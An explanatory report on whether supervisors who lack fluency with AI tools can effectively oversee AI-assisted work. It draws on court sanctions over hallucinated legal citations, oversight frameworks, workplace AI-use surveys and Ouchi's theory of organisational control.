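# Whether supervisors who lack fluency with AI tools can oversee AI-assisted work

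## What does it take to oversee AI-assisted work?

Overseeing AI-assisted work means checking and correcting work that someone else produced with an AI tool, or that an AI system produced alone. A supervisor here is anyone who answers for the result, such as a law partner, a senior doctor or an engineering manager. Many supervisors learned their profession before chatbots existed, and some have hardly used one, though they may know the work very well. Researchers, courts and regulators disagree about whether knowing the work is enough to catch a tool's mistakes, or whether a supervisor must also know the tool.

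In the Mississippi lawsuit *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a young associate at the plaintiff's firm researched a court memorandum with several tools, including the chatbot Grok, according to a January 2026 post on LexBlog, a site for legal blogs. The memorandum cited one case that did not exist and three that did not hold what it claimed. The associate and her supervising partner both signed it. The partner had not checked the citations, despite knowing that the associate had run into trouble with AI before. The court disqualified both lawyers from the case.

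The partner presumably had *domain expertise*, which is knowledge of the work itself, in this case the law. *Tool fluency* is practical knowledge of what an AI tool does well, how it fails, and how its output depends on instructions and inputs. The associate may have had some tool fluency, since she had recently attended a course on AI use. A supervisor has a *fluency gap* when they know less about the tool than the person who used it, or less than overseeing it requires.

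The partner could have examined the memorandum in two ways. *Output review* means judging the finished work without looking at how it was made, such as by reading the argument and opening each cited case. *Process review* means judging how the associate made it, including the tools, instructions, inputs and checks she used. A partner who relies on output review alone may not realise that the associate used AI. Leslie Levin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, says in the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations* that a lawyer generally can't tell from a brief whether its author used AI. Process review needs records, and the standing order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a federal case in California, suggests that lawyers save every prompt.

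### Monitoring and intervention

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It has two parts, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring is observing what the system does and produces, and comparing that with a standard such as a performance threshold, a law or a professional norm. Intervention is acting on a problem found through monitoring, such as by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the decision to someone else. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. "Meaningful oversight" has the same sense here, so a signature that changes nothing does not qualify, even if it has legal force.

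"Deliberate" means that somebody has to give a particular person the job. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Judge issues public admonition, $12,000 sanctions for hallucinations* (2026) describes a motion that an experienced lawyer wrote with ChatGPT, the first time he had done so. He meant to check the citations but never did. His partners did not read the motion. An associate read it and made a few changes, but nobody had asked the associate to check the citations. Local counsel looked it over briefly and filed it. By this definition, none of these lawyers was overseeing the work.

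Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success, each harder than the one before. *Handover* requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Error detection* requires the overseer to notice a bad output that the system presents as good and decide whether to override it. *Synergy* requires the overseer to reject bad outputs and keep good ones well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. A partner who rejected every AI-assisted citation would catch all the false ones but still fall short of synergy. Signing a brief calls mostly for error detection, and the natural measure is the *detection rate*, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. The partner in *Billups* found none of the four errors, a detection rate of zero.

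The framework also separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the job, the AI system, any people who use it, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer includes the people who monitor and intervene, along with their software, time and authority. In one of the paper's examples, the task layer includes an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans and a radiologist who uses the marks to reach a diagnosis. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. One person can have a role in both layers. The *Billups* associate, for example, was using Grok and was also the first person in a position to catch its errors. When an AI agent works alone, the task layer may include no one who could catch its errors.

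Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework for high-risk systems and tried it on four worked cases (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics). These cases tested whether the framework helps people think through an arrangement, not whether organisations that adopt it suffer less harm.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions.

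- **Causal power:** the overseer can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can defeat this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
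- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests their proper weight.

Each of the four conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree required depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they regard it as something that helps a person meet the conditions, and they think an incompetent overseer is unlikely to meet them. Tool fluency likewise matters because it can help a supervisor meet the conditions, but it is not itself a condition of effective oversight.

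Fluency with AI tools mainly improves epistemic access. A partner who has never used a chatbot can still refuse to sign, be rested and attentive, and care deeply about accuracy. But they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, that an invented citation looks like a real one, or that certain questions to the associate would reveal the invention. Fluency also affects causal power somewhat, since a partner who can't operate the tool depends on the associate to rerun or correct the work. The conditions can also affect one another. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), which ended in a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one.

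Epistemic access requires sufficient knowledge, though, and tool fluency is only one way to get it. A law partner who opens every cited case will find an invented one even without knowing anything about AI tools. But checking everything takes a lot of work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what the system could do and how it reached its decisions, and they preferred to use its strengths and weaknesses to decide what to check. The study is better evidence of how a few people experienced the work than of how many errors they caught. Still, it suggests that fluency may help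 someone who already knows the subject spend limited time on the most likely errors.

Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A supervisor who doesn't understand the tool may lack epistemic access but can still be to blame for missing its errors, because people can be at fault for failing to learn what their job requires. They also warn against reading their account as law, and at least one court has treated ignorance as part of the offence. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, Justice Linda Kevins (2026) found that a supervising attorney who did not "really know how to use any AI stuff" could not adequately supervise an associate's use of it (the associate denied using AI, but the judge was unconvinced).

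### How language models fail

Grok and ChatGPT run on large language models, which compose text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. They can produce a citation with a plausible name, court and year for a case that doesn't exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) defines *hallucination* as fluent text that neither the training data nor the source documents support. It distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details, such as the author or year. Legal work adds a third kind of error, in which the case is real but the account of what the court decided is false. Three of the four bad citations in *Billups* were of this kind. A quick database search would show only that the case exists, so someone has to read the case to catch the error.

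*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on producing citations and found that between 14% and 95% of the citations were invalid, depending on the model. Newer models may do better than any of these, but the range still matters to supervisors because good experience with one tool is a poor guide to another.

Output also depends on what the user asks for and supplies. Thomson's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief* recounts how a lawyer in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* uploaded a finished draft to his firm's own AI tool and told it to add supporting federal case law from Wyoming. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motion did not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier test on economics topics in which an old model, GPT-3.5, became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised. *GhostCite*, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from online search or from having the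 model reason step by step. The evidence is thin and the models differ, but it suggests that the subject of a request matters more than its phrasing. If so, a supervisor gains more from knowing which requests are risky than from learning to write clever prompts.

Polish is weak evidence of accuracy. People who put effort into tidy footnotes and confident prose usually take some care over the content too, but a language model produces both just as easily when the content is false. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which 18% of invented references carried a hyperlink, compared with 5% of real ones, and every invented reference named a real journal. Appearance can still help a reader spot invented references. The judge in *Wadsworth* noted that the invented cases lacked page references, and that some lacked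 the full dates legal databases normally insert. A lawyer who had read the motion could have noticed this with no knowledge of AI.

People often don't check AI-assisted work, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues explain that this is most likely with systems that usually work well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. A long run without bad consequences can produce what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Fluency doesn't obviously protect against this, since frequent users see the longest runs of good results. A partner who signs off on the work may also not know that a suggestion came from a machine. If an associate has accepted a wrong suggestion, the partner may approve it out of ordinary trust in a colleague.

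### Three abilities and two gaps

Checking well is a separate skill that involves choosing what to verify, consulting an independent source, and doing so even when the work looks fine. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) makes a related distinction between a "Duty to Verify", which means confirming that cited cases are real and support the point, and a "Duty of Expertise". A person can have tool fluency, domain expertise or checking skill and still lack one of the others. Brinsa's blog post *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. When told, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

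| Person answering for the work | Tool fluency | Domain expertise | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising attorney in *Cassata* (Kevins) | None, by his own account | Yes | His review raised no alarm |
| Chair of a firm's AI subcommittee (Brinsa) | Probably | Yes | Poor, even after a warning |
| Experts overseeing an AI grader (Faas and colleagues) | Wanted more insight into the system | Yes | Often exhaustive, and frustrating |
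| A manager who uses chatbots daily and approves a legal memo (hypothetical) | Yes | No | Can confirm that a case exists, but not that it applies |

Chairing a committee is weak evidence of fluency, so the second row needs some caution. The field that studies language models provides better evidence that knowing the technology doesn't make people check its output. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports an audit of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. The auditors found invented references in 295 of them, and the share rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Peer reviewers at these conferences know language models about as well as anyone does, yet these papers passed their review. The audit can't show how many false references the reviewers caught, or whether they regarded checking references as their job.

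Knowing less about an AI tool than the worker does is different from understanding the tool poorly. The lawyer who wrote his first motion with ChatGPT may have known no more about it than his partners did, in which case all of them understood it poorly. Conversely, a partner may know far less than an associate who uses these systems every day, but still know that citations can be false and that someone must read the cases.

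How well supervisors can understand what an AI system is doing depends on how familiar they are with it. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight increasingly requires AI-specific skills, including an understanding of how models behave and fail, though how much of this a given job requires is an open question. In a law firm, the gap in AI knowledge between a partner and an associate also affects whether the partner can question the associate's account of how the work was done, and whether the partner can safely rely on the associate's knowledge instead. In *Billups*, false citations reached the court even though the associate had taken the course.

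## Do supervisors know less about AI tools than the people they supervise?

Surveys show that supervisors in the United States use AI at work more, on average, than the people under them. This is the opposite of the familiar picture, which *Billups* fits, of a junior person taking up a new tool and a senior one signing the result. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* puts frequent use in the second quarter of 2026 at 51% among leaders, 36% among managers and 26% among individual contributors, who manage nobody. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* describes leaders as "managers of managers". The gap between leaders and individual contributors has grown from 8 percentage points in 2023 to 25.

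| Share using AI at least a few times a week (Gallup) | Leaders | Managers | Individual contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2023 | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 44% | 30% | 23% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 51% | 36% | 26% |
| February 2026, only where the employer makes AI available | 67% | 52% | 46% |

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) gives the wording behind these figures. Gallup first tells people that AI means a computer doing or improving a task that a person would normally do, then asks, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", with answers from "daily" to "never". It surveyed 22,368 employed adults in the autumn of 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*, and 23,717 in February 2026. Gallup sells management advice, but it recruits its panel by random sampling and weights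 the answers to match the population, as Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. Its series is therefore better evidence than most surveys that software vendors commission.

Part of the gap comes from the kind of work people do. Leaders more often have desk jobs, while individual contributors include warehouse workers as well as law associates. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 40% of people whose jobs could be remote used AI frequently in late 2025, compared with 17% of everyone else. The last row of the table removes some of this effect by leaving out employers that provide no AI tools. The gap between managers and individual contributors in that row is only 6 points, and desk work probably explains some of it.

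Averages are also a poor guide to any particular supervisor. In the organisations that made AI available, 48% of managers were not frequent users and 46% of individual contributors were. If managers and staff were paired at random, about 22% of pairs would have a frequent user working for a manager who was not one, and about 28% would have the reverse. Managers and staff in real teams may be more alike than this, since managers influence their staff. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* found that 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supported AI were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. So some junior staff who are keen on AI do work for managers who hardly use it, but this is probably not the typical case.

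Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In a British survey of more than 3,400 people by the recruitment company Indeed and the pollster YouGov, 57% of business leaders used AI at work, compared with 45% of employees. The consultancy BCG (2026) surveyed nearly 12,000 people in more than a dozen markets and found that 74% of frontline employees used AI daily or several times a week, up from about 50% in earlier years. That is almost three times Gallup's figure for American individual contributors, but BCG's survey covers different countries and probably different kinds of worker, and BCG sells advice on adopting AI. Still, if frontline use is rising that fast, senior people may not keep their lead.

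### Seniority within a profession

Gallup's ranks don't fit the professions well. Gallup's definition of a manager includes a law partner who directly supervises two associates, however senior the partner is, and an attending physician who supervises residents (doctors still in specialist training). The relevant comparison for them is between managers and individual contributors, where the gap is smaller. Associates and residents are also more likely than the average individual contributor to have a graduate degree and to spend the day reading and writing.

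Makridis reports AI use by rank and by occupation, but not by rank within an occupation, so the data don't show whether law partners use AI more than their associates, or attending physicians more than residents. In early 2026, roughly 28% to 35% of people in legal occupations used AI frequently, compared with 57% in computing and mathematics. The figure for the health-care industry was in the high 20s, but it includes both surgeons and receptionists.

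Makridis finds that the rate of frequent AI use is about 0.2 percentage points lower for each additional year of age, after controlling for education, full-time work and other personal characteristics. A 30-year age gap would therefore mean a difference of about 6 points, far less than the difference between leaders and individual contributors. But age might matter more than rank in a profession where everyone has similar education and does similar desk work. A senior partner could use AI somewhat less than her associates, even though leaders generally use it more than their staff.

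### Three views of managers' readiness

*Managers aren't ready to lead the AI talent they're hiring* (Dunham, 2026) reports another survey by Indeed and YouGov, in which 45% of managers felt equipped to lead "AI-native" staff, who turn to AI by default for most of their work, and only 13% felt strongly equipped. Another 43% felt poorly equipped or not equipped at all, according to HR Dive. Among managers who already led such staff, nearly half said their staff had more AI skill than they did, yet almost nine in ten felt able to lead them. Evidently many managers don't think they need to match their staff's AI skill. The survey reached only 300 hiring decision-makers, so the group already leading such staff must be small. Indeed also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it earns its money from recruitment.

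Heads of human resources are more doubtful. *AI's Effect on Workplace Culture* (Meinen and Mulherin, August 2026) reports a survey of 102 HR chiefs who belong to a Gallup roundtable. Half were not very or not at all confident that their managers could guide employees in using AI, though 57% said they were training managers to do so. In October 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) reported that only 8% of HR leaders believed their managers had the skills to use AI effectively, but its announcement gives no sample size for that figure.

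The evidence on employees' views comes mostly from software companies with a commercial interest in the subject. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 American workers commissioned by WalkMe, which makes software that helps employees use other software. It found that 53.6% had felt that a senior leader did not fully understand the AI strategy that leader was promoting. In a Harris Poll for the workforce-software company UKG, 49% of workers aged 18 to 28 said their managers did not fully understand AI's potential, according to Fair Play Talks. TechIntelPro reports that 91% of employees in a survey by Acorn, which sells training software, considered managers unprepared for AI skills.

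These views can all be accurate because the surveys asked about different things. Managers rated their own ability to lead people, HR chiefs rated how well managers could guide others, and WalkMe's respondents judged senior leaders rather than their own bosses. Respondents could also answer yes to WalkMe's question on the basis of one bad meeting. And if half of HR chiefs lack confidence in their managers, that does not mean half of managers are incapable, because an HR chief with a thousand managers may be thinking of the weakest hundred.

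People at different levels of an organisation also see different parts of it. SmarterX's *New Data Shows a Huge Gap Between Executives and Employees on AI* describes a survey of 5,000 office workers by Section, a company that sells AI training. In the survey, 80% of top executives said their company provided AI tools with clear access and processes, but only 32% of individual contributors agreed. Executives may know that a policy exists but not that few people can follow it.

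Nobody in these surveys rated managers' ability to notice when AI-assisted work is wrong, which matters most for oversight. Dunham interviewed two business professors who addressed oversight more directly. Stephan Meier of Columbia Business School says, "You don't need to be an Excel wizard to manage people who use Excel", and thinks the same is true of AI. Wen Wen of the University of Texas at Austin says managers need a clear idea of what AI can produce alone before they can see what an employee contributed.

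Meier is probably right about leading people, but the comparison is weaker for checking their work. A manager can open a spreadsheet cell and read the formula, but a chatbot's answer doesn't include a record of how the model produced it. Wen's requirement is a modest form of tool fluency that a manager could meet without becoming quick at using the tool.

### Frequency of use and skill

Gallup's definition of a frequent user covers both someone who has a chatbot summarise the morning's meetings every day and an engineer who runs several coding agents and tests what they produce. Its broad definition of AI could also include software that doesn't use language models. A senior lawyer who uses AI every day for emails may therefore count as a frequent user and still not know that it can invent a case.

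Most AI use is fairly simple. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 16% for coding. Frequency of use is somewhat informative, because frequent users also did more kinds of work with AI. Among frequent users, 22% used it for coding, compared with 8% of infrequent users, and the figures for automation were almost the same. But using AI for more kinds of work is not evidence that a person checks the results.

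Section tried to sort people by what they do with AI instead of how often they use it. It classed 69% of its respondents as "experimenters", who use AI only for basic tasks such as rewriting emails, and 3% as practitioners or experts. Section sells training, so it has an interest in finding that people need it. But if the result is even roughly right, most supervisors and most of their staff have little fluency, and the difference between them matters less than how far both fall short of what the work requires.

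Confidence is no better a guide. WalkMe found that 90% of workers felt confident using AI, although only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. Acorn's *The State of Learning for AI Fluency Report 2026* (2026) found that 82% of individual contributors were not confident that they knew how to apply AI in their jobs, while 96% of executives were confident that they did. The conflict between the two figures for workers is a good reason not to rely on either, though part of it may come from wording, since a person can be comfortable with a chatbot without seeing how to use it in their job.

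The WalkMe survey also gives some reason to doubt that young workers are as fluent as they seem. Generation Z workers were the most confident age group, at 94.1%, but 45% of them admitted pretending to be more skilled with AI than they were, compared with 13% of baby boomers. Similarly, 31% of Generation Z workers said that overstating their skill had caused a real problem at work, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Older workers may have had fewer occasions to pretend, or may be less willing to admit it. Still, a partner who assumes that a young associate understands the tool could be relying on knowledge the associate doesn't have.

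Gallup, WalkMe and Indeed all relied on what people said about themselves or their bosses. None of them measured detection rates, and it would take experiments to find out whether AI literacy raises those rates. The surveys do establish that senior people have, on the whole, had at least as much practice with AI as their staff. That counts against the idea that most supervisors are unfamiliar with the technology, but how fluent they are remains largely unknown.

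### Concealed AI use

In the WalkMe survey, 32.5% of workers admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. This is an imprecise measure of how many workers hide AI use from their managers, because the person deceived could be a client or a colleague, and some workers will not have admitted it even to a pollster. The fall may mean that workers are telling their managers more. It may also mean that more workers now think of an AI draft as their own work, in which case fewer would answer yes even if their managers knew no more than before. WalkMe's interpretation, that workers are "becoming more comfortable", fits either explanation.

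Gallup's figures also suggest that some employees use AI that their employer did not arrange. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, but only 37% said their organisation had adopted it. So at least 8% of employees used AI without knowing whether their employer had adopted it or believing that it had not, and Kemp suggests that some of them used personal tools. By August 2026 the two figures were 53% and 49%, which lowers the minimum to 4%. Employees who use a personal chatbot are not necessarily hiding it, but their prompts stay in their own accounts, where a supervisor can't inspect them.

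Even a supervisor who is fluent with AI tools can't review how someone used them if that person hides it. A law partner might use chatbots every day and know exactly how they invent cases, but if her associate doesn't mention using one, she has no reason to ask how he used it. Even if she suspects he did, she can't examine prompts she doesn't have. Asking him directly helps only if he answers honestly, and he may not if he expects her to think less of the work.

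She can still review the output and open every cited case. But she no longer knows which passages came from the tool, so she can't use her knowledge of its weaknesses to decide what to check first. Kyle M.K., an adviser at Indeed, tells Dunham that managers of AI-native teams must focus more on the output and less on the process. When staff conceal their AI use, a manager has only the output to judge, and has to check all of it as if a machine might have written any part.

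## How does not knowing the tool weaken a supervisor's review?

A supervisor who doesn't know an AI tool can make mistakes even when staff are open about using it. Fluency can matter at five points: deciding what to delegate, asking staff how they did the work, choosing where to look for errors, judging their assurances about it, and deciding how to fix any problems. Suppose a housing economist at a consultancy has 20 years' experience but has never used a chatbot. She asks a junior analyst for a report on a city's rental market, and he tells her he will use a chatbot to draft it.

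### Deciding what to delegate

The economist first has to decide which parts of the report the analyst may give to the chatbot. Her sense of difficulty is a poor guide, because language models fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard (a pattern called the "jagged frontier"). She might insist that he do the forecast himself but let the chatbot compile the list of earlier studies, which seems simple. If the chatbot works from memory, it can easily invent some of the studies. She still knows from her domain expertise which parts matter most to the client, so she can assign those to a person regardless of what the tool can do.

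Misjudging the tool's accuracy affects what people delegate to it. In the experiments in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, and they revised that belief only about half as much as the evidence warranted. In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who overestimates the AI delegates too much, which can lower quality, while one who underestimates it does more by hand and loses some of the benefit.

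The economist could leave the decision to the analyst, who knows the tool better. But the analyst may delegate more to the tool than the firm would want, because he weighs the firm's interest against the effort he saves himself (*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, 2026).

It isn't clear how much fluency would help her here. AI literacy had no reliable effect on delegation in the belief-updating experiments. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. Average bids fell from 27 cents to 21 cents as the number of errors rose from one to five. Whether the tool had failed on the simplest or the most complex diagrams made no significant difference. Diagrams are very different from rental markets, but people may notice how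 often a tool fails and still learn little from which tasks it fails on.

Some of the knowledge a supervisor needs to review AI-assisted work doesn't exist yet. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the rules and guidance on AI for New York's courts and lawyers. Under these, lawyers should understand each tool's limits and check its output in proportion to the task. Williams argues that doing so requires evidence nobody has about how often the tools fail at legal work, how serious the failures are, and how easily a reviewer can spot them.

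### Asking how the analyst made the report

An economist who reviews an analyst's draft without knowing the tool will probably ask whether the analyst checked it. One who is fluent would ask which files the analyst uploaded, whether the chatbot could search the web, and which passages it wrote. If the analyst uploaded last year's rent data by mistake, the report's figures could all be consistent with each other and still be wrong. An economist who knows the market but not the tool would notice a large discrepancy, such as a rent that is far too low for its district, but probably not a difference of 4%.

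A supervisor may also learn less from talking with junior staff than she used to. They reveal where their work is weak by hesitating or asking questions, and they can now ask a chatbot those questions instead. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analysed 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked people how they used AI at work. Where an interview touched on AI covering for a worker's uncertainty, the worker went along with this in 93% of cases and resisted it in 2%. One medical student asked OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, questions they were too nervous to ask a senior doctor, and sometimes used it to check a plan before presenting it to one. The senior doctor then hears a confident plan and has less reason to probe it.

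The fluency gap may encourage workers to hide their AI use. Van Nuenen and colleagues describe workers who hide it from managers but discuss it freely with peers, and suggest this is partly because peers can recognise it and managers often can't. A software developer said his team shared its tools internally but that they "completely hide it from management". He had finished one assignment in 16 minutes and let his employer think it had taken a day. These are people's own accounts, and a language model did most of the classifying, so the study's percentages are rough.

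### Choosing where to look

Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which appear in the output, from errors of omission, where the output lacks something it should include. The economist can look up an invented study, which is an error of commission. But if the report fails to mention that the city capped rent increases last spring, nothing in the text shows that this information is missing.

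A supervisor who doesn't know the tool is likely to look for errors in the wrong places. For example, a supervisor who has read many reports by junior analysts knows that they get growth rates wrong and overstate their conclusions. She has probably never met an analyst who made up a study, as AI tools sometimes do, so she checks the arithmetic and skips the references.

She is much better able to find the missing rent cap. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, but this seems too strong for an expert reader, who already knows what such a report should cover. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing medical notes caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of the instruction files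 that programmers write for coding agents. About 25% of the human reviewers' comments concerned something missing, compared with 5% of the AI reviewers'.

### Judging assurances and choosing a remedy

Suppose the analyst says he has checked every reference. He might have used a check like that of a technical writer whom Van Nuenen and colleagues interviewed. The writer tells the AI to give the first sentence of the main text of each source it cites, and said, "So far, that always works." This sounds like a sensible test to someone who doesn't know the tool. A fluent supervisor would ask whether the chatbot had opened the sources, because a model that can invent a study can also invent its first sentence.

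The economist can test the analyst's understanding without being fluent in AI tools. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which analyses programmers' discussions of AI-assisted work, describes people who don't understand the code they submit, and recommends that teachers use oral exams and in-person walkthroughs. She could ask the analyst why he expects rents to rise faster in the north of the city. If he can't explain, he has probably left the thinking to the chatbot. A good answer is reassuring about the argument, but three of his references could still be false.

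A supervisor who doesn't know the tool may treat an invented study as an isolated mistake by the employee, correct the reference and tell him to be more careful. A fluent supervisor would suspect every reference that came from the same request to the tool. Domain expertise still helps the less fluent supervisor judge how serious the error is and whether to warn a client who has already seen a draft.

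A supervisor might also ask another AI system to check the report, which is reasonable for some kinds of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would take up a reviewer's time. Extra AI opinions may also add less than extra human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers, and the AI reviewers' points overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' did.

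How a supervisor words her request to an AI checker also matters. Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of medical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how often the flawed note got the lower score. It did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. The checkers did better when the researchers had them list every fact in the consultation and look for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. An economist who simply asks a chatbot whether anything is missing should therefore put little trust in a "no".

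### Ouchi's account of control

William Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) helps explain why a fluency gap matters more for some work than for other work. Ouchi argues that a manager can monitor only what workers do and what they produce. Monitoring what they do is useful only if the manager knows which steps lead to a good result, and monitoring what they produce is useful only if the manager can measure it with reasonable precision. Ouchi gives an example of each of the four combinations in which these two conditions are met or not met.

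| | Good knowledge of how the work produces the result | Imperfect knowledge of how the work produces the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is easy to measure** | Monitor the steps or the output (Apollo moon programme) | Monitor the output (women's fashion boutique) |
| **Output is hard to measure** | Monitor the steps (tin can plant) | Rely on selection, training and shared values (research laboratory) |

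In a tin can plant, a manager who sees the workers and machines following the right steps knows that proper cans are coming out, even without looking at them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique's owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns. In the Apollo programme, NASA could both specify every step and see whether the capsule came back. A research laboratory can do neither, since no rules guarantee a discovery and its value may take decades to emerge. The company that runs it therefore relies on what Ouchi calls "clan" control, hiring scientists whose long training has given them the right values and encouraging rituals such as seminars and publication.

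Ouchi wrote about whole organisations, but the table can be applied to a single supervisor. A fluency gap moves her from the left column to the right. This should do the least harm where she can easily measure the output, because she loses one of two methods and still has the other. It should do the most harm where she can't, because she loses her only method and must trust the person who did the work.

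Fluency moves a supervisor only part of the way to the left column, because nobody understands a language model as well as a plant manager understands how tin cans are made. A fluent supervisor knows that some steps make errors more likely, but no set of steps guarantees a good report. The check also has to come before anyone relies on the work. The economist could measure the accuracy of a two-year rent forecast perfectly after two years, but by then the client will have set its prices. Apollo's managers could measure their output too, but one failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers watched every step.

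Different parts of the same report also belong in different cells. The economist can check directly whether a cited study exists. She can't tell from the report alone whether the analyst used the right rent file, but she can if he records which files he uploaded, much as in the tin can plant. To spot omissions, she has only her own knowledge of the market.

The table also helps explain why she told the analyst to "be more careful". *Organizational Control Two Functions*, an earlier study by Ouchi and Maguire of employees at five levels of hierarchy, concluded that managers control behaviour where they know which actions lead to the desired results, because only then can they give appropriate instructions. She can't tell the analyst what he should have done differently because she doesn't know.

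### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these losses might add up. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that each report contains on average 0.3 invented sources, 0.2 omissions and 0.1 wrong inputs, or 0.6 errors in all. The number that remains after review is:

Errors left = sum of (errors of each kind × (1 − detection rate))

Each cell in the last three columns gives a detection rate, followed by the errors left.

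| Kind of error | Errors per report | No fluency | Fluent | No fluency, but a required source check and a record of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | 0.3 | 0.2, leaving 0.24 | 0.9, leaving 0.03 | 0.9, leaving 0.03 |
| Omissions | 0.2 | 0.3, leaving 0.14 | 0.5, leaving 0.10 | 0.3, leaving 0.14 |
| Wrong inputs | 0.1 | 0, leaving 0.10 | 0.6, leaving 0.04 | 0.4, leaving 0.06 |
| **Total left** | **0.60 before review** | **0.48** | **0.17** | **0.23** |

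Over 100 reports, the economist would let through 48 errors without fluency and 17 with it. If she lacked fluency but her firm required someone to check every source and record every input, she would let through 23. The two requirements would prevent 25 of the 31 extra errors, and the source check alone would prevent 21.

Most of the extra errors are invented sources, even though these are the easiest to check. This is consistent with the conclusion from Ouchi's table, because the table describes what a supervisor is able to measure, and she won't measure it unless she knows that she should. Once the firm requires the check, her lack of fluency no longer matters for invented sources, but it still matters for omissions, where neither requirement helps.

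The result depends heavily on the mix of errors. If the detection rates stay the same but the mix is 0.1 invented sources, 0.4 omissions and 0.1 wrong inputs, the three totals become 0.46, 0.25 and 0.35, and the requirements would prevent only about half of the extra errors.

A firm may also find it hard to learn its own mix of errors. *One note in three* (2026) audited medical notes that AI "scribes" had drafted from recordings of consultations. Omissions made up 23% of the errors it verified, whereas Fox and colleagues cite human audits in which the share was 54% to 86%. *One note in three* attributes its low figure to its method, because its panel confirmed 25% of suspected fabrications but only 6% of suspected omissions. A firm that counts only the errors its reviewers find will likewise underestimate the kinds they are bad at finding.

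The detection rates matter just as much. The fluent supervisor catches 0.9 of invented sources only if she opens them. If she knows that chatbots invent studies but is too busy to check, and catches only 0.2, she leaves 0.38 errors per report, more than the economist with the two requirements. Her 0.5 rate for omissions is also doubtful, because knowing the subject probably helps more in spotting them than knowing the tool. If that rate were 0.3 and she still caught 0.9 of invented sources, she would leave 0.21 errors, almost the same as the economist's 0.23.

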